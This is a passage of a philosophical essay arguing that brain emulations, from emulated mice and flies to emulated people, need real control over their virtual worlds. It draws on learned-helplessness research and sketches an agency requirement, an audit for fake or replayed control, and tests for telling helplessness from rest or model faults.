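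Baratta and colleagues describe experiments in which blocking one type of noradrenaline receptor in the raphe prevented inescapable shock from making rats fearful and bad at escaping. Blocking one type of serotonin receptor during the later test also prevented these effects. So a model that got either receptor wrong could look like a good copy of a rat and still respond to stress quite differently.

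Zanichelli and colleagues also count glia among the features whose importance is unsettled. The evidence suggests that glia matter for control, and a model made only of neurons might miss their effect. Chen and colleagues found that zebrafish larvae need signals from glia to give up normally. *Calcium dynamics in habenular astrocytes regulate active coping within behavioral transitions* reports a similar result in mice, which kept actively struggling for longer when experimenters disrupted calcium signals in the glia of the lateral habenula.

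Leaving out parts of the brain's biology would not necessarily make an emulation safer. If passivity is an unlearned response to stress, but an animal has to learn that it has control, then a rodent model with working serotonin cells and fixed connections might have the harmful response and be unable to learn the protective one. Giving it levers would then not help, and its operator would do better to keep it away from stressors.

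Eon's fly cannot learn either, so there is no reason to give it control for its own sake. But living flies behave differently after shocks they could not control, so the question would reopen for a future model that could learn.

Premise 2 is strongest for an emulated rat, because researchers have traced the circuit in living rats and could check the emulation against them. They would still have to find out which kind of control helps each emulated rat, since turning a wheel does not protect females.

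The evidence about circuits is weaker for an emulated person. Baratta and colleagues are not certain which part of the human prefrontal cortex corresponds to the region that restrains the raphe in rats. Even in rats, perhaps 5% of that region's output cells connect to the raphe, so a model could reproduce most of the region correctly and still get this pathway wrong. But a person's interest in control doesn't depend on this pathway alone. She may want to decide where she lives, whom she sees and what she works on. An emulation that remembered her life but had no such wishes would hardly be a faithful copy. Unlike a mouse, it could also tell the operator what it wanted.

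Emma is a harder case because she is not a copy of anyone. Early in her development, she spends a very long time in brain states that no living person has been in, and Bradley and Saad warn that she might suffer in ways people cannot imagine. For the same reason, we cannot assume that control would help her as it helps us. The more an operator alters an emulation, the less we can infer about its needs from research on the original.

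### What the two theories of helplessness imply

Under Maier and Seligman's 1976 theory, uncontrollability itself causes the harm, so operators would have to avoid it everywhere, even in how they provide food. Their later theory attributes the harm to prolonged aversive events, which would make control only a partial remedy.

| Virtual environment | Theory of 1976 | Later theory |
|---|---|---|
| Prolonged pain, no control | Harmful because acts are useless | Harmful because the pain is prolonged |
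| Prolonged pain, with control | No helplessness | No helplessness if the brain detects control, but other harms remain |
| Pleasant events, no control | Some harm, such as slower learning | No harm predicted |
| Pleasant events, with control | No harm | No harm, but no immunization either |

The difference affects what an operator should do first. Suppose a heat lamp makes an emulated mouse uncomfortable for hours. On the older theory, giving the mouse a switch addresses the cause of its helplessness. On the later theory, the lamp is the cause, so the operator should remove it if possible. Bostrom's suggestion to adapt the Three Rs of animal research (replacement, reduction and refinement) to digital minds leads to the same priority. Refinement includes relieving pain as well as providing suitable housing and enrichment, so an operator who gave a mouse interesting levers but left it in avoidable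 pain would be neglecting half of what refinement requires.

An opponent of the argument can further argue that if the later theory is right and the operator has removed everything unpleasant, research on learned helplessness gives hardly any reason to provide control.

This objection is largely correct. *Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing* applies the brain research to real buildings. That makes some sense for residents who have been through prolonged adversity, but an emulation that has known only comfort has no such history.

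However, the later theory explains only one kind of passivity. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a review from 2025, still describes helplessness as something that animals and people learn from repeated failure. An emulation in a pleasant but unresponsive world might learn it too, much as zebrafish and students gave up after painless failures. But giving up doesn't show that an animal feels worse.

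The rest of the case for control in a pleasant world comes from captive animals, such as the marmosets that controlled an extra light. That evidence is thinner and mostly concerns primates. Premise 3 is therefore well supported for unpleasant environments, but for pleasant ones it is plausible for people and monkeys and uncertain for mice.

### Should operators expose emulations to adversity?

Rats gain lasting protection only from control over a stressor, and Baratta and colleagues infer that a person who experiences only positive events may be impossible to immunize. An emulation raised in perfect comfort might therefore cope very badly with its first serious setback. Should its operator arrange some adversity that it can control?

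Parents do something like this. Baratta and colleagues give the example of a child who falls off a skateboard. Her parents should help her work out what went wrong rather than teach her to avoid skateboards. Parents accept some falls because they cannot remove every hard surface from the world, but an operator can remove them from a virtual environment. If nothing will ever hurt an emulation, it does not need immunization, and hurting it to immunize it would only do harm.

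The operator often can't promise such a future. The emulation might move to a world run by someone else, or control a robot outside the computer. A technical fault might cut it off from its friends. Emma's makers sell her to the public and prepare special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes. Some resistance to stress might help her cope with these buyers, but she would be better off if her makers didn't sell her.

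Even when adversity is likely, the rat experiments are a poor model to follow. They used 100 shocks, which did some harm even with control, and they do not show how much less adversity would be enough. Something milder might work, since Baratta and colleagues report that winning contests against other rodents activates the same prefrontal region and changes the strength of its synapses. A virtual mouse could compete for a warm spot without being shocked, though whether winning would protect it from later stress is a separate question.

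Baratta and colleagues report that a single dose of ketamine, an anaesthetic that also relieves depression, protected rats from the effects of inescapable shock a month later, without any need for earlier adversity. Ketamine activates the prefrontal cells that restrain the raphe, and seems to change their pathway in the same way that control does. A sufficiently detailed emulation might respond similarly to simulated ketamine. So although immunizing a rat through control requires a stressor, there may be ways to immunize it without one.

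An emulation of an adult starts with whatever protection the original had, and most adults have dealt with plenty of trouble they could control. The question of whether to immunize therefore arises mainly for emulations raised from infancy and perhaps for those of laboratory animals. Later copies of an immunized emulated mouse would start out protected without going through the same experience, but they would also start with any damage it had done.

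Emma's makers subject her to social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement, but only to test whether her goals stay acceptable. An operator could describe almost any cruelty of this kind as toughening. Before accepting that excuse, we should ask for evidence that a later stressor is likely, that the operator cannot prevent it, and that the exposure protects this kind of emulation. Nobody could provide evidence for the last of these today.

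### Who decides whether an emulation has control

Premise 4 seems true because the operator sets the rules of the environment, even if nobody ever deliberately chooses them. Webb mentions *DesktopFly*, a simulated fly that lives on the desktop of a Mac. Anyone who runs it becomes an operator, probably without wondering what the fly can affect. These people are not being cruel, but premise 4 still applies to them because they can change the fly's world and the fly cannot.

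A more troubling problem is that an operator who gives an emulation control can also take it away. The vulnerability that Chomanski describes is smaller if more people can supply what the emulation needs, if the need is less important, or if rules limit the suppliers' freedom to refuse.

Chomanski does not apply this idea to control, but it applies there too. An emulated mouse with a working lever is still vulnerable because the operator could disconnect the lever at any time, and losing it could itself be stressful, as it was for the monkeys that lost theirs.

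Adults often choose to be vulnerable, as when they board a plane, but an emulation cannot agree to its vulnerability before it exists. Chomanski therefore thinks institutions have to protect it. A government could license people who make emulations, inspect their work and punish abuse. He doubts this would work well, because the officials would be as imperfect as the operators and interest groups might capture the licensing body. He cites studies which found that investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing, and he finds little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people and animals in experiments.

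He is more hopeful about competition. Emulated people who earned money could pay an agency to protect them and switch to a rival if they were dissatisfied. They might also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes. Companies and governments would then protect them out of self-interest.

But switching is itself a form of control. An operator who won't let an emulation sign a contract or move to another computer won't lose it to a rival agency. Somebody would first have to force operators to let emulations leave, which would again require the kind of authority Chomanski distrusts. The emulation would also have to keep what it earned, but Emma works without pay.

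Chomanski accepts that emulated animals could not use such a market. He suggests allowing other people to sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, so that they would profit from finding abuse. He notes that they would also profit if abuse continued, though companies that insured operators might help limit this. Existing law is not encouraging, since the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice most common in research, and a mouse may well be the first mammal anyone emulates.

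### Whether anything else would do as well

Premise 5 is the easiest to overstate. An operator could instead fake control or edit the emulation so that it no longer needed any, but removing everything aversive is more attractive. Sandberg told Live Science that researchers could give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. According to the later theory of helplessness, this would remove the main cause of the harm.

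Bradley and Saad object that disabling Emma's pain centre would probably impair her ability to function. They add that it is difficult to prevent one mental state without changing the rest of a person's psychology. The objection seems strongest for an emulation that has to work in the physical world, where pain warns of damage. In a virtual garden, an operator could leave the pain system intact and make sure nothing triggers it.

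But a painless world can still be dull. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on a talk by Sandberg, virtual environments might prove too boring for their inhabitants and need improvement. To relieve the boredom, the operator might have to reintroduce some unpleasantness, because solving problems and learning skills involve occasional failure, which can be frustrating. Removing every frustration would also remove most of what makes a challenge worth taking on.

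Suppose an operator prevents an emulated mouse's pain and also brings it food, warmth and novelty exactly when it wants them. It is unclear whether the mouse would gain much from having levers as well. In practice, though, no operator could know so exactly when the mouse wants things without giving it something like a lever.

An operator might instead try to make up for a lack of control with extra pleasure. Bradley and Saad discuss a general version of this idea and quote Schwitzgebel's reply that he could not justify punching a colleague in the nose by pointing out that he had once supported a large pay rise for her. They add that pleasure for one copy of Emma cannot compensate another copy. This is a good answer for people, but a mouse has no sense of having been wronged, and if only the overall quality of its life matters, enough pleasure might make up for having no control.

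Another possibility is to create minds that are happy without control. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to want above all to plunge into the sun and send back data. Bradley and Saad doubt whether it is right to make such a being. They also point out that engineers could write Sun Probe's values from the start, whereas an emulation begins with values from human brains. To make an emulation content without control, the operator would have to train those values out of it, which raises the problem of manipulation again.

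Premise 5 is therefore convincing for emulated people, plausible for monkeys and doubtful for mice. The doubt weakens the argument only a little, because an operator can remove the heat lamp and also provide levers for food and light. A substitute for control defeats the conclusion only if control would then add no benefit, or too little to justify providing it.

### Experiments, bad choices, cost and security

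Neuroscientists would want emulations partly for experiments, and many experiments need the same input every time. If an emulated mouse can look away, the experimenter no longer decides what it sees. Animal research already faces similar conflicts. Bostrom describes how, in the United Kingdom, every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods needs a licence, and every application must weigh the harms against the benefits.

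His suggestion to adapt the Three Rs could help, although he leaves the details to others. Replacement might mean showing the recorded scene to a model of the visual system alone. Reduction should be easier than with living animals, because a researcher could record every simulated neuron in a single run. For refinement, the experimenter could keep the open loop short and return the mouse to a responsive world between trials. This would also be good for the science, because an experimenter who runs a long open loop may end up studying an animal that, like the zebrafish, has stopped trying.

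An emulation with real control can also use it badly. An emulated mouse that gets food by pressing a lever might overeat. But the argument doesn't require control over everything, so the operator could limit the calories or keep the virtual body healthy regardless of what the mouse eats. Overruling an emulated human adult is harder to justify, since we generally let competent adults take risks with their own lives. Some of her options, such as erasing her own memories, would have no close parallel in ordinary life. A waiting period before anything irreversible would protect her from rash decisions while leaving the final choice to her.

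The main cost of providing control would probably be the designers' time rather than computing, because somebody has to create a world with enough in it worth controlling. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse emulation would need about 100 trillion operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top graphics chip of 2025 could do the arithmetic, but holding the model in memory would take four to seven. Adding a lever to the environment would add almost nothing to these requirements.

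Operators may still refuse to pay for control. Bradley and Saad compare emulations to farm animals. Many shoppers prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that had a good life, and companies that sell an emulation's labour would face the same pressure to keep prices low. Operators could still have a duty to provide control, but the comparison suggests that many would neglect it if it were voluntary, which is a reason to make it a requirement.

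A company might reply that if it spends time on welfare, a less scrupulous rival will get ahead and treat emulations worse. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons this way, they will create the race they fear. That is true, but one company cannot end a race alone, so the company's reply is another reason for a rule that binds every company.

Emulated people pose a serious security problem because someone who could act outside her virtual world might copy herself or damage other systems. Operators would have good reason to limit what she could reach. But most everyday control does not raise this problem. An emulated mouse can shred its bedding, and an emulated person can heat her house and choose her work, without any connection to the outside.

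But she may want to leave. Bradley and Saad argue that freedom within a virtual world does not make up for confinement in it, because locking up an innocent person is wrong however freely she can move around the prison. If they are right, an operator who cannot safely let her out wrongs her even if everything in her world responds to what she does. They would delay making such emulations until somebody has solved these problems. The need for security may justify limiting an emulated person's control, but it is a better reason not to create her than to run her in a world where nothing she does has any effect.

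## What an agency requirement would specify and how it could be tested

No published code appears to specify what control operators should give an emulation. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* offers principles for developing brain emulation, but its main themes are personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) already requires laboratories to give live animals "a degree of control and choice over their environment".

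An agency requirement would oblige operators to give emulated minds real control over things that matter to them. Judging by the research on animals, it might ask operators to provide:

1. a closed loop that responds fast enough for the emulated species
2. a way to end or leave any unpleasant event
3. control over outcomes the emulation cares about, as shown by preference tests
4. challenges that suit its abilities
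5. some tasks that keep its goal-directed system at work
6. continued access to control it already has, with no abrupt removal
7. a say in pausing, copying and changes to the environment, if it can understand them.

Nobody has tried to write such a list, and the evidence is much stronger for some items than for others. The requirement would cover only emulations that can learn, because only they could benefit from it.

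### A responsive world with exits

If the world responds too late, an emulation may not connect the response with what it did. Experiments on living animals in virtual reality give some idea of how much delay is acceptable. In a test of *BonZeb*, a software package for tracking zebrafish, 16 fish held in place swam over projected stripes that took an average of 64.1 milliseconds to respond to their movements. Most of the delay came from the projector. The fish still adjusted, swimming in longer and more frequent bouts when their swimming moved the stripes only half as far as normal.

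So 64 milliseconds seems fast enough for a zebrafish holding its position, but other animals and tasks may need a faster loop. Even a 15-millisecond step might be too slow for an escape response, which Eon Systems has not yet given its fly. To set a limit for a species, researchers could lengthen the delay for living animals until their behaviour changes. *A cerebellar internal model calibrates a feedback controller involved in sensorimotor control* describes experiments that added such a delay for young zebrafish.

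The limit should apply to the emulation's own time. If a computer runs a mouse's brain and its world at a tenth of normal speed, a response that takes half a second on the operator's clock takes only 50 milliseconds for the mouse. If the operator speeds up the brain but not the world, the mouse will find the world sluggish.

Some unpleasant events may remain after the operator has removed those that serve no purpose. The emulation needs an exit from these that it can find quickly. Rats took 15 to 20 shocks to master the wheel, which is far too many, so the exit should rely on something the animal already does, such as running into a burrow. The event should also end by itself after a short time, because an emulation that had given up could otherwise stay in it for hours.

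Other minds can be unpleasant too. Littlewood and colleagues recommend that animals be able to influence or avoid their contact with people. For contact between animals, Browning and Veit suggest doors that open for one animal without letting the others follow. An operator could easily program such a door.

### Finding out what matters

No rule can list the outcomes that matter to every emulation, because people are poor at guessing them. Few keepers would have expected saki monkeys to choose the sound of traffic. Browning and Veit report that researchers have used touchscreens to test the preferences of animals as different as black bears and turtles. Touchscreens may also reduce the risk that the experimenter unintentionally hints at an option.

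A tester can measure how much an animal wants each option by steadily increasing the work needed to get it. Cows, for example, will work as hard to reach an automatic brush as to reach fresh food. An operator could test an emulated mouse the same way by raising the number of lever presses each outcome requires. The operator would have to repeat the test from time to time because preferences change.

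Challenges need similar care. Zoo Atlanta gave its orangutans a touchscreen, on which they first matched pictures to earn food and later painted in colours they chose, without a food reward. Browning and Veit consider the painting closer to pure play, and warn that an animal that has to complete computer tasks to eat ends up with less choice. An emulation should therefore get food, warmth and rest without having to solve puzzles, and any puzzles should offer something extra. They could become harder when the emulation nearly always succeeds and easier when it starts to give up.

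The hardest item to specify is how to keep the goal-directed system engaged, because nobody knows which everyday tasks would do so. Without that system, control did not protect rats. Changing the environment occasionally might help, since a mouse would then have to keep track of what its actions achieve. The welfare tool that Neufuss and colleagues developed for zoo apes already records how often keepers change the climbing supports, from only when something breaks to more than four times a year.

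An operator could check for habit by letting the mouse eat its fill and then seeing whether it still presses for food. If the model is detailed enough, the operator could also look at activity in the two regions of the simulated striatum. But most habits are fine, and an emulated person would not want to think about every light switch. The rule should probably apply only to a few tasks, especially those that end something unpleasant.

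### What devices for animals teach

Scientists have worked for more than 50 years on devices that let animals operate computers, a field now called animal–computer interaction. They have learned that a device has to suit the animal's body and senses. For instance, researchers have built "touchscreens" that respond to echolocation. An emulated mouse might do better with levers it can feel with its whiskers than with pictures.

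A device should also work at all hours. Browning and Veit point out that keepers are away for much of the day or night, when many activities are unavailable. A mouse is most active at night, so it should have control whether or not the operator is awake.

Giving one animal control can impose on another. In one project, pet parrots could video-call another parrot of their choice. The project gave them no way to decline a call, although Browning and Veit think this would be simple to add. Orangutans have been aggressive towards each other around a shared device, and suggested remedies include several devices or a limit on each animal's time. An operator can easily copy a virtual lever for every mouse, but control over company is harder to provide because the other mouse may want to be alone.

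Browning and Veit acknowledge several limits of such technology. Animals cannot help design it, so it may reflect what people think animals want. It is expensive, and large animals break it. It could also become an excuse for neglect if keepers gave a lonely animal digital playmates instead of real ones. Breakage is hardly a problem in software, but the other concerns also apply to emulated animals. Giving an emulated mouse a scripted companion instead of another emulated mouse would be like giving a real animal a digital playmate instead of a real one.

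They reject the objection that computers make an animal's life less natural. They think welfare depends on what the animal experiences, and that simulated environments can provide many of the benefits of real ones. If they are right, a virtual world could give a mouse more control than any wild mouse has, and it wouldn't have to imitate a field or a cage.

### Keeping control and having a say

The main reason to forbid abrupt removal of control is that young monkeys produced more cortisol when their lever stopped working. The experiment did not compare sudden with gradual loss, so it is only a sensible guess that phasing control out slowly would do less harm. Providing a replacement first and leaving both in place for a while would be safer. The rule would also have to cover maintenance accidents, such as a software update that disconnects a lever or a restored backup that erases a nest the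 animal has built.

An emulated person could have a say in much more than her surroundings. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that if a digital mind can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent. The same reasoning seems to apply to pausing or copying an emulated person. Bradley and Saad imagine that Emma's performance drops sharply after about a hundred subjective years unless her makers reset her. Her makers would have a strong commercial reason to reset her whether or not she agreed.

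Even without manipulation, consent offers limited protection. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited workforce. One safeguard they propose is to let an earlier saved version of a mind observe the effects of a later change to that mind and approve or veto it. An operator could also use this safeguard for changes to the environment. But the earlier version would be a person too, and somebody would have to decide what happened to her after she gave her verdict.

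Copying raises a related problem. Sandberg asked in Live Science whether a contract would bind both copies of a person who had signed it. A person can agree to be copied, but she can hardly agree on the copy's behalf to everything that will happen to it afterwards, so the copy should have its own say from the start.

An emulated mouse cannot understand any of this, but its operator could at least save its complete state before ending a run, so that the run could resume later. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that spending about 0.1% of an AI project's budget on such storage may be reasonable.

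### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an emulated mouse has real control. The mouse's world contains four devices. For each device, a log records every period in which the mouse could have used it, whether it did, and whether the outcome followed within a few seconds. The auditor computes the contingency for each outcome, which is the chance of the outcome when the mouse uses the device minus the chance when it doesn't. The auditor also measured how many presses the mouse would make for each outcome in earlier preference tests, when every device worked. The numbers are invented.

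| Outcome | After a press | Without a press | Contingency | Most presses the mouse will make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat lamp goes off | 190 of 200 (95%) | 15 of 300 (5%) | 0.90 | 50 |
| Extra food arrives | 180 of 200 (90%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 0.80 | 60 |
| Door to a companion opens | 60 of 100 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0 | 40 |
| Wall light changes colour | 50 of 50 (100%) | 0 of 500 (0%) | 1.00 | 2 |

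The button for the companion's door is fake. The door opens just as often when the mouse leaves the button alone, but a casual observer might think the button works because the door opens after most presses.

The switch for the wall light works perfectly, but the mouse hardly cares about the light. Lincoln Park Zoo in Chicago gave its snow monkeys similar control when it let them pick names for their offspring on a touchscreen, though the names presumably meant nothing to the monkeys. The auditor should not average the contingencies, because an operator could then improve the score by adding useless switches. The average for the first three outcomes is 0.57, and including the wall light raises it to 0.68.

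The log should record the commands that leave the mouse's brain as well as the movements of its body. If the body's own software, like the gait controllers of Eon's fly, happened to walk the mouse onto a lever, a tester who saw only the movements would wrongly conclude that the mouse had tried to press it.

Even a good log cannot prove that the mouse's acts affect its environment. If the operator reset the mouse and replayed a recorded day to it, as with the woman in the virtual house, its acts would no longer have any effect, but the log would show the same contingencies as before.

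To detect a replay, the auditor has to interfere with the mouse's actions. On another day, a program picks ten of the mouse's 200 presses for food at random and stops them from reaching the virtual world. In a real loop, food should arrive after about one of the ten blocked presses, because it arrives 10% of the time even without a press, and after about 171 of the other 190. In a replay, food would arrive after about nine of the ten, because the recording plays the same way whatever the mouse does. If food followed 90% of presses whether or not they were blocked, the chance of it following at most one of the ten would be about one in 100 million.

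Weak control takes more trials to confirm. If food followed 60% of the presses that reached the virtual environment and 40% of the presses that were blocked, ten blocked presses would provide little evidence of control, and the auditor would need roughly 50. The auditor could also alter the effects of actions rather than block them. Living zebrafish swim more when swimming moves the scene less. If an emulated zebrafish did not make this adjustment, either the loop between its actions and its senses would be broken or the emulation would be a poor model.

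Blocking presses of the food lever does a little harm. It lowers the lever's success rate from 90% to 86% for a day, but the mouse can eat elsewhere. The auditor should spread the blocked presses out, since Chen and colleagues found that zebrafish stop swimming when their efforts keep failing. Blocking the lever that turns off the heat lamp would be worse, and is usually unnecessary. To test whether that lever works, the auditor can copy the virtual world without the mouse, feed it the recorded commands with some presses deleted, and see whether the lamp responds. Blocking a few presses of the wall switch in the live run then shows that the mouse is not watching a recording.

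A dishonest operator might show the auditor one world and run the mouse in another, so inspections would have to cover the software actually running, and would preferably be unannounced. Operators may object that this exposes their trade secrets. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector with full access that reports any crime and then discards its memories of the visit. An ordinary program would be enough to check levers, and would not create another mind that needs protection.

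### What passivity might mean

The audit measures what the operator provides, so it can miss a mouse that has working levers but is still doing badly. Neufuss and colleagues note that observing the animals reflects their welfare more accurately than listing their resources, but that unvalidated tools can miss poor welfare or raise false alarms. Passivity is the obvious warning sign, since it may mean the mouse is helpless. But a mouse may also lie still because it is resting, because it has everything it wants, or because the model is faulty.

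Activity can also be misleading. Chen's zebrafish swam harder than usual just before they gave up, so a burst of effort may be the first sign that an emulation's actions have stopped having an effect.

An auditor can begin by checking in the log whether the mouse gets up again after resting and whether it uses its levers when it is hungry or cold. The next step might be an exploration task, which places little burden on the mouse: a door opens onto a new room with unfamiliar objects. A rested mouse would normally investigate, but one that stays put might be content, frightened or helpless.

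An escape task gives clearer results. The floor becomes uncomfortably warm, an easy exit opens, and the warmth stops after a few seconds even if the mouse does nothing. If the mouse doesn't leave, the auditor can guide it through the exit several times, as Seligman and Maier's group did with helpless dogs. The expected results below are inferences from the animal experiments.

| Cause of passivity | New room | Easy escape | After guided practice |
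|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | Explores after waking | Escapes | Not needed |
| Satisfaction | May or may not explore | Escapes | Not needed |
| Helplessness | Often stays put | Often fails | Improves |
| Faulty model | Depends on the fault | Depends on the fault | Little change if it cannot learn |

The last two are the hardest to tell apart. Knowing how living animals behave in the same virtual task would help. In *Adult zebrafish can learn Morris water maze-like tasks*, Islam, Torigoe and colleagues (2024) trained living fish in virtual reality to find an invisible safe zone to avoid something unpleasant. Researchers could give an emulated zebrafish the same task and compare its learning with that of the living fish.

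They could also test the model before anything bad has happened to it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe ZAPBench, a benchmark in which models of young zebrafish receive 10 seconds of recorded brain activity and have to predict the next 30. The paper suggests combining such predictions with tests of behaviour and experiments that disturb particular neurons. A model that did badly from the start is more likely to be faulty than helpless. A model could also predict 30 seconds of activity well and still be faulty, because it might lack the slow changes that make an animal helpless for days.

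An escape task also raises an ethical problem because it has to make the mouse uncomfortable. A helpless mouse, the kind the auditor is looking for, will endure the most discomfort. Testing a copy doesn't avoid this, since the copy would feel whatever the original would have felt. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. Resetting the mouse afterwards would erase its memory of the test, but it would still have felt the discomfort.

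The auditor should therefore use an escape task only when the log and the new room leave real doubt, and only if the answer would change what the operator does. Often it would not, because guiding a passive mouse to food or a warm nest and giving it more to do would help if it were helpless and do little harm if it were only resting. An emulated person could say what was wrong, unless her operator had edited her to be content.
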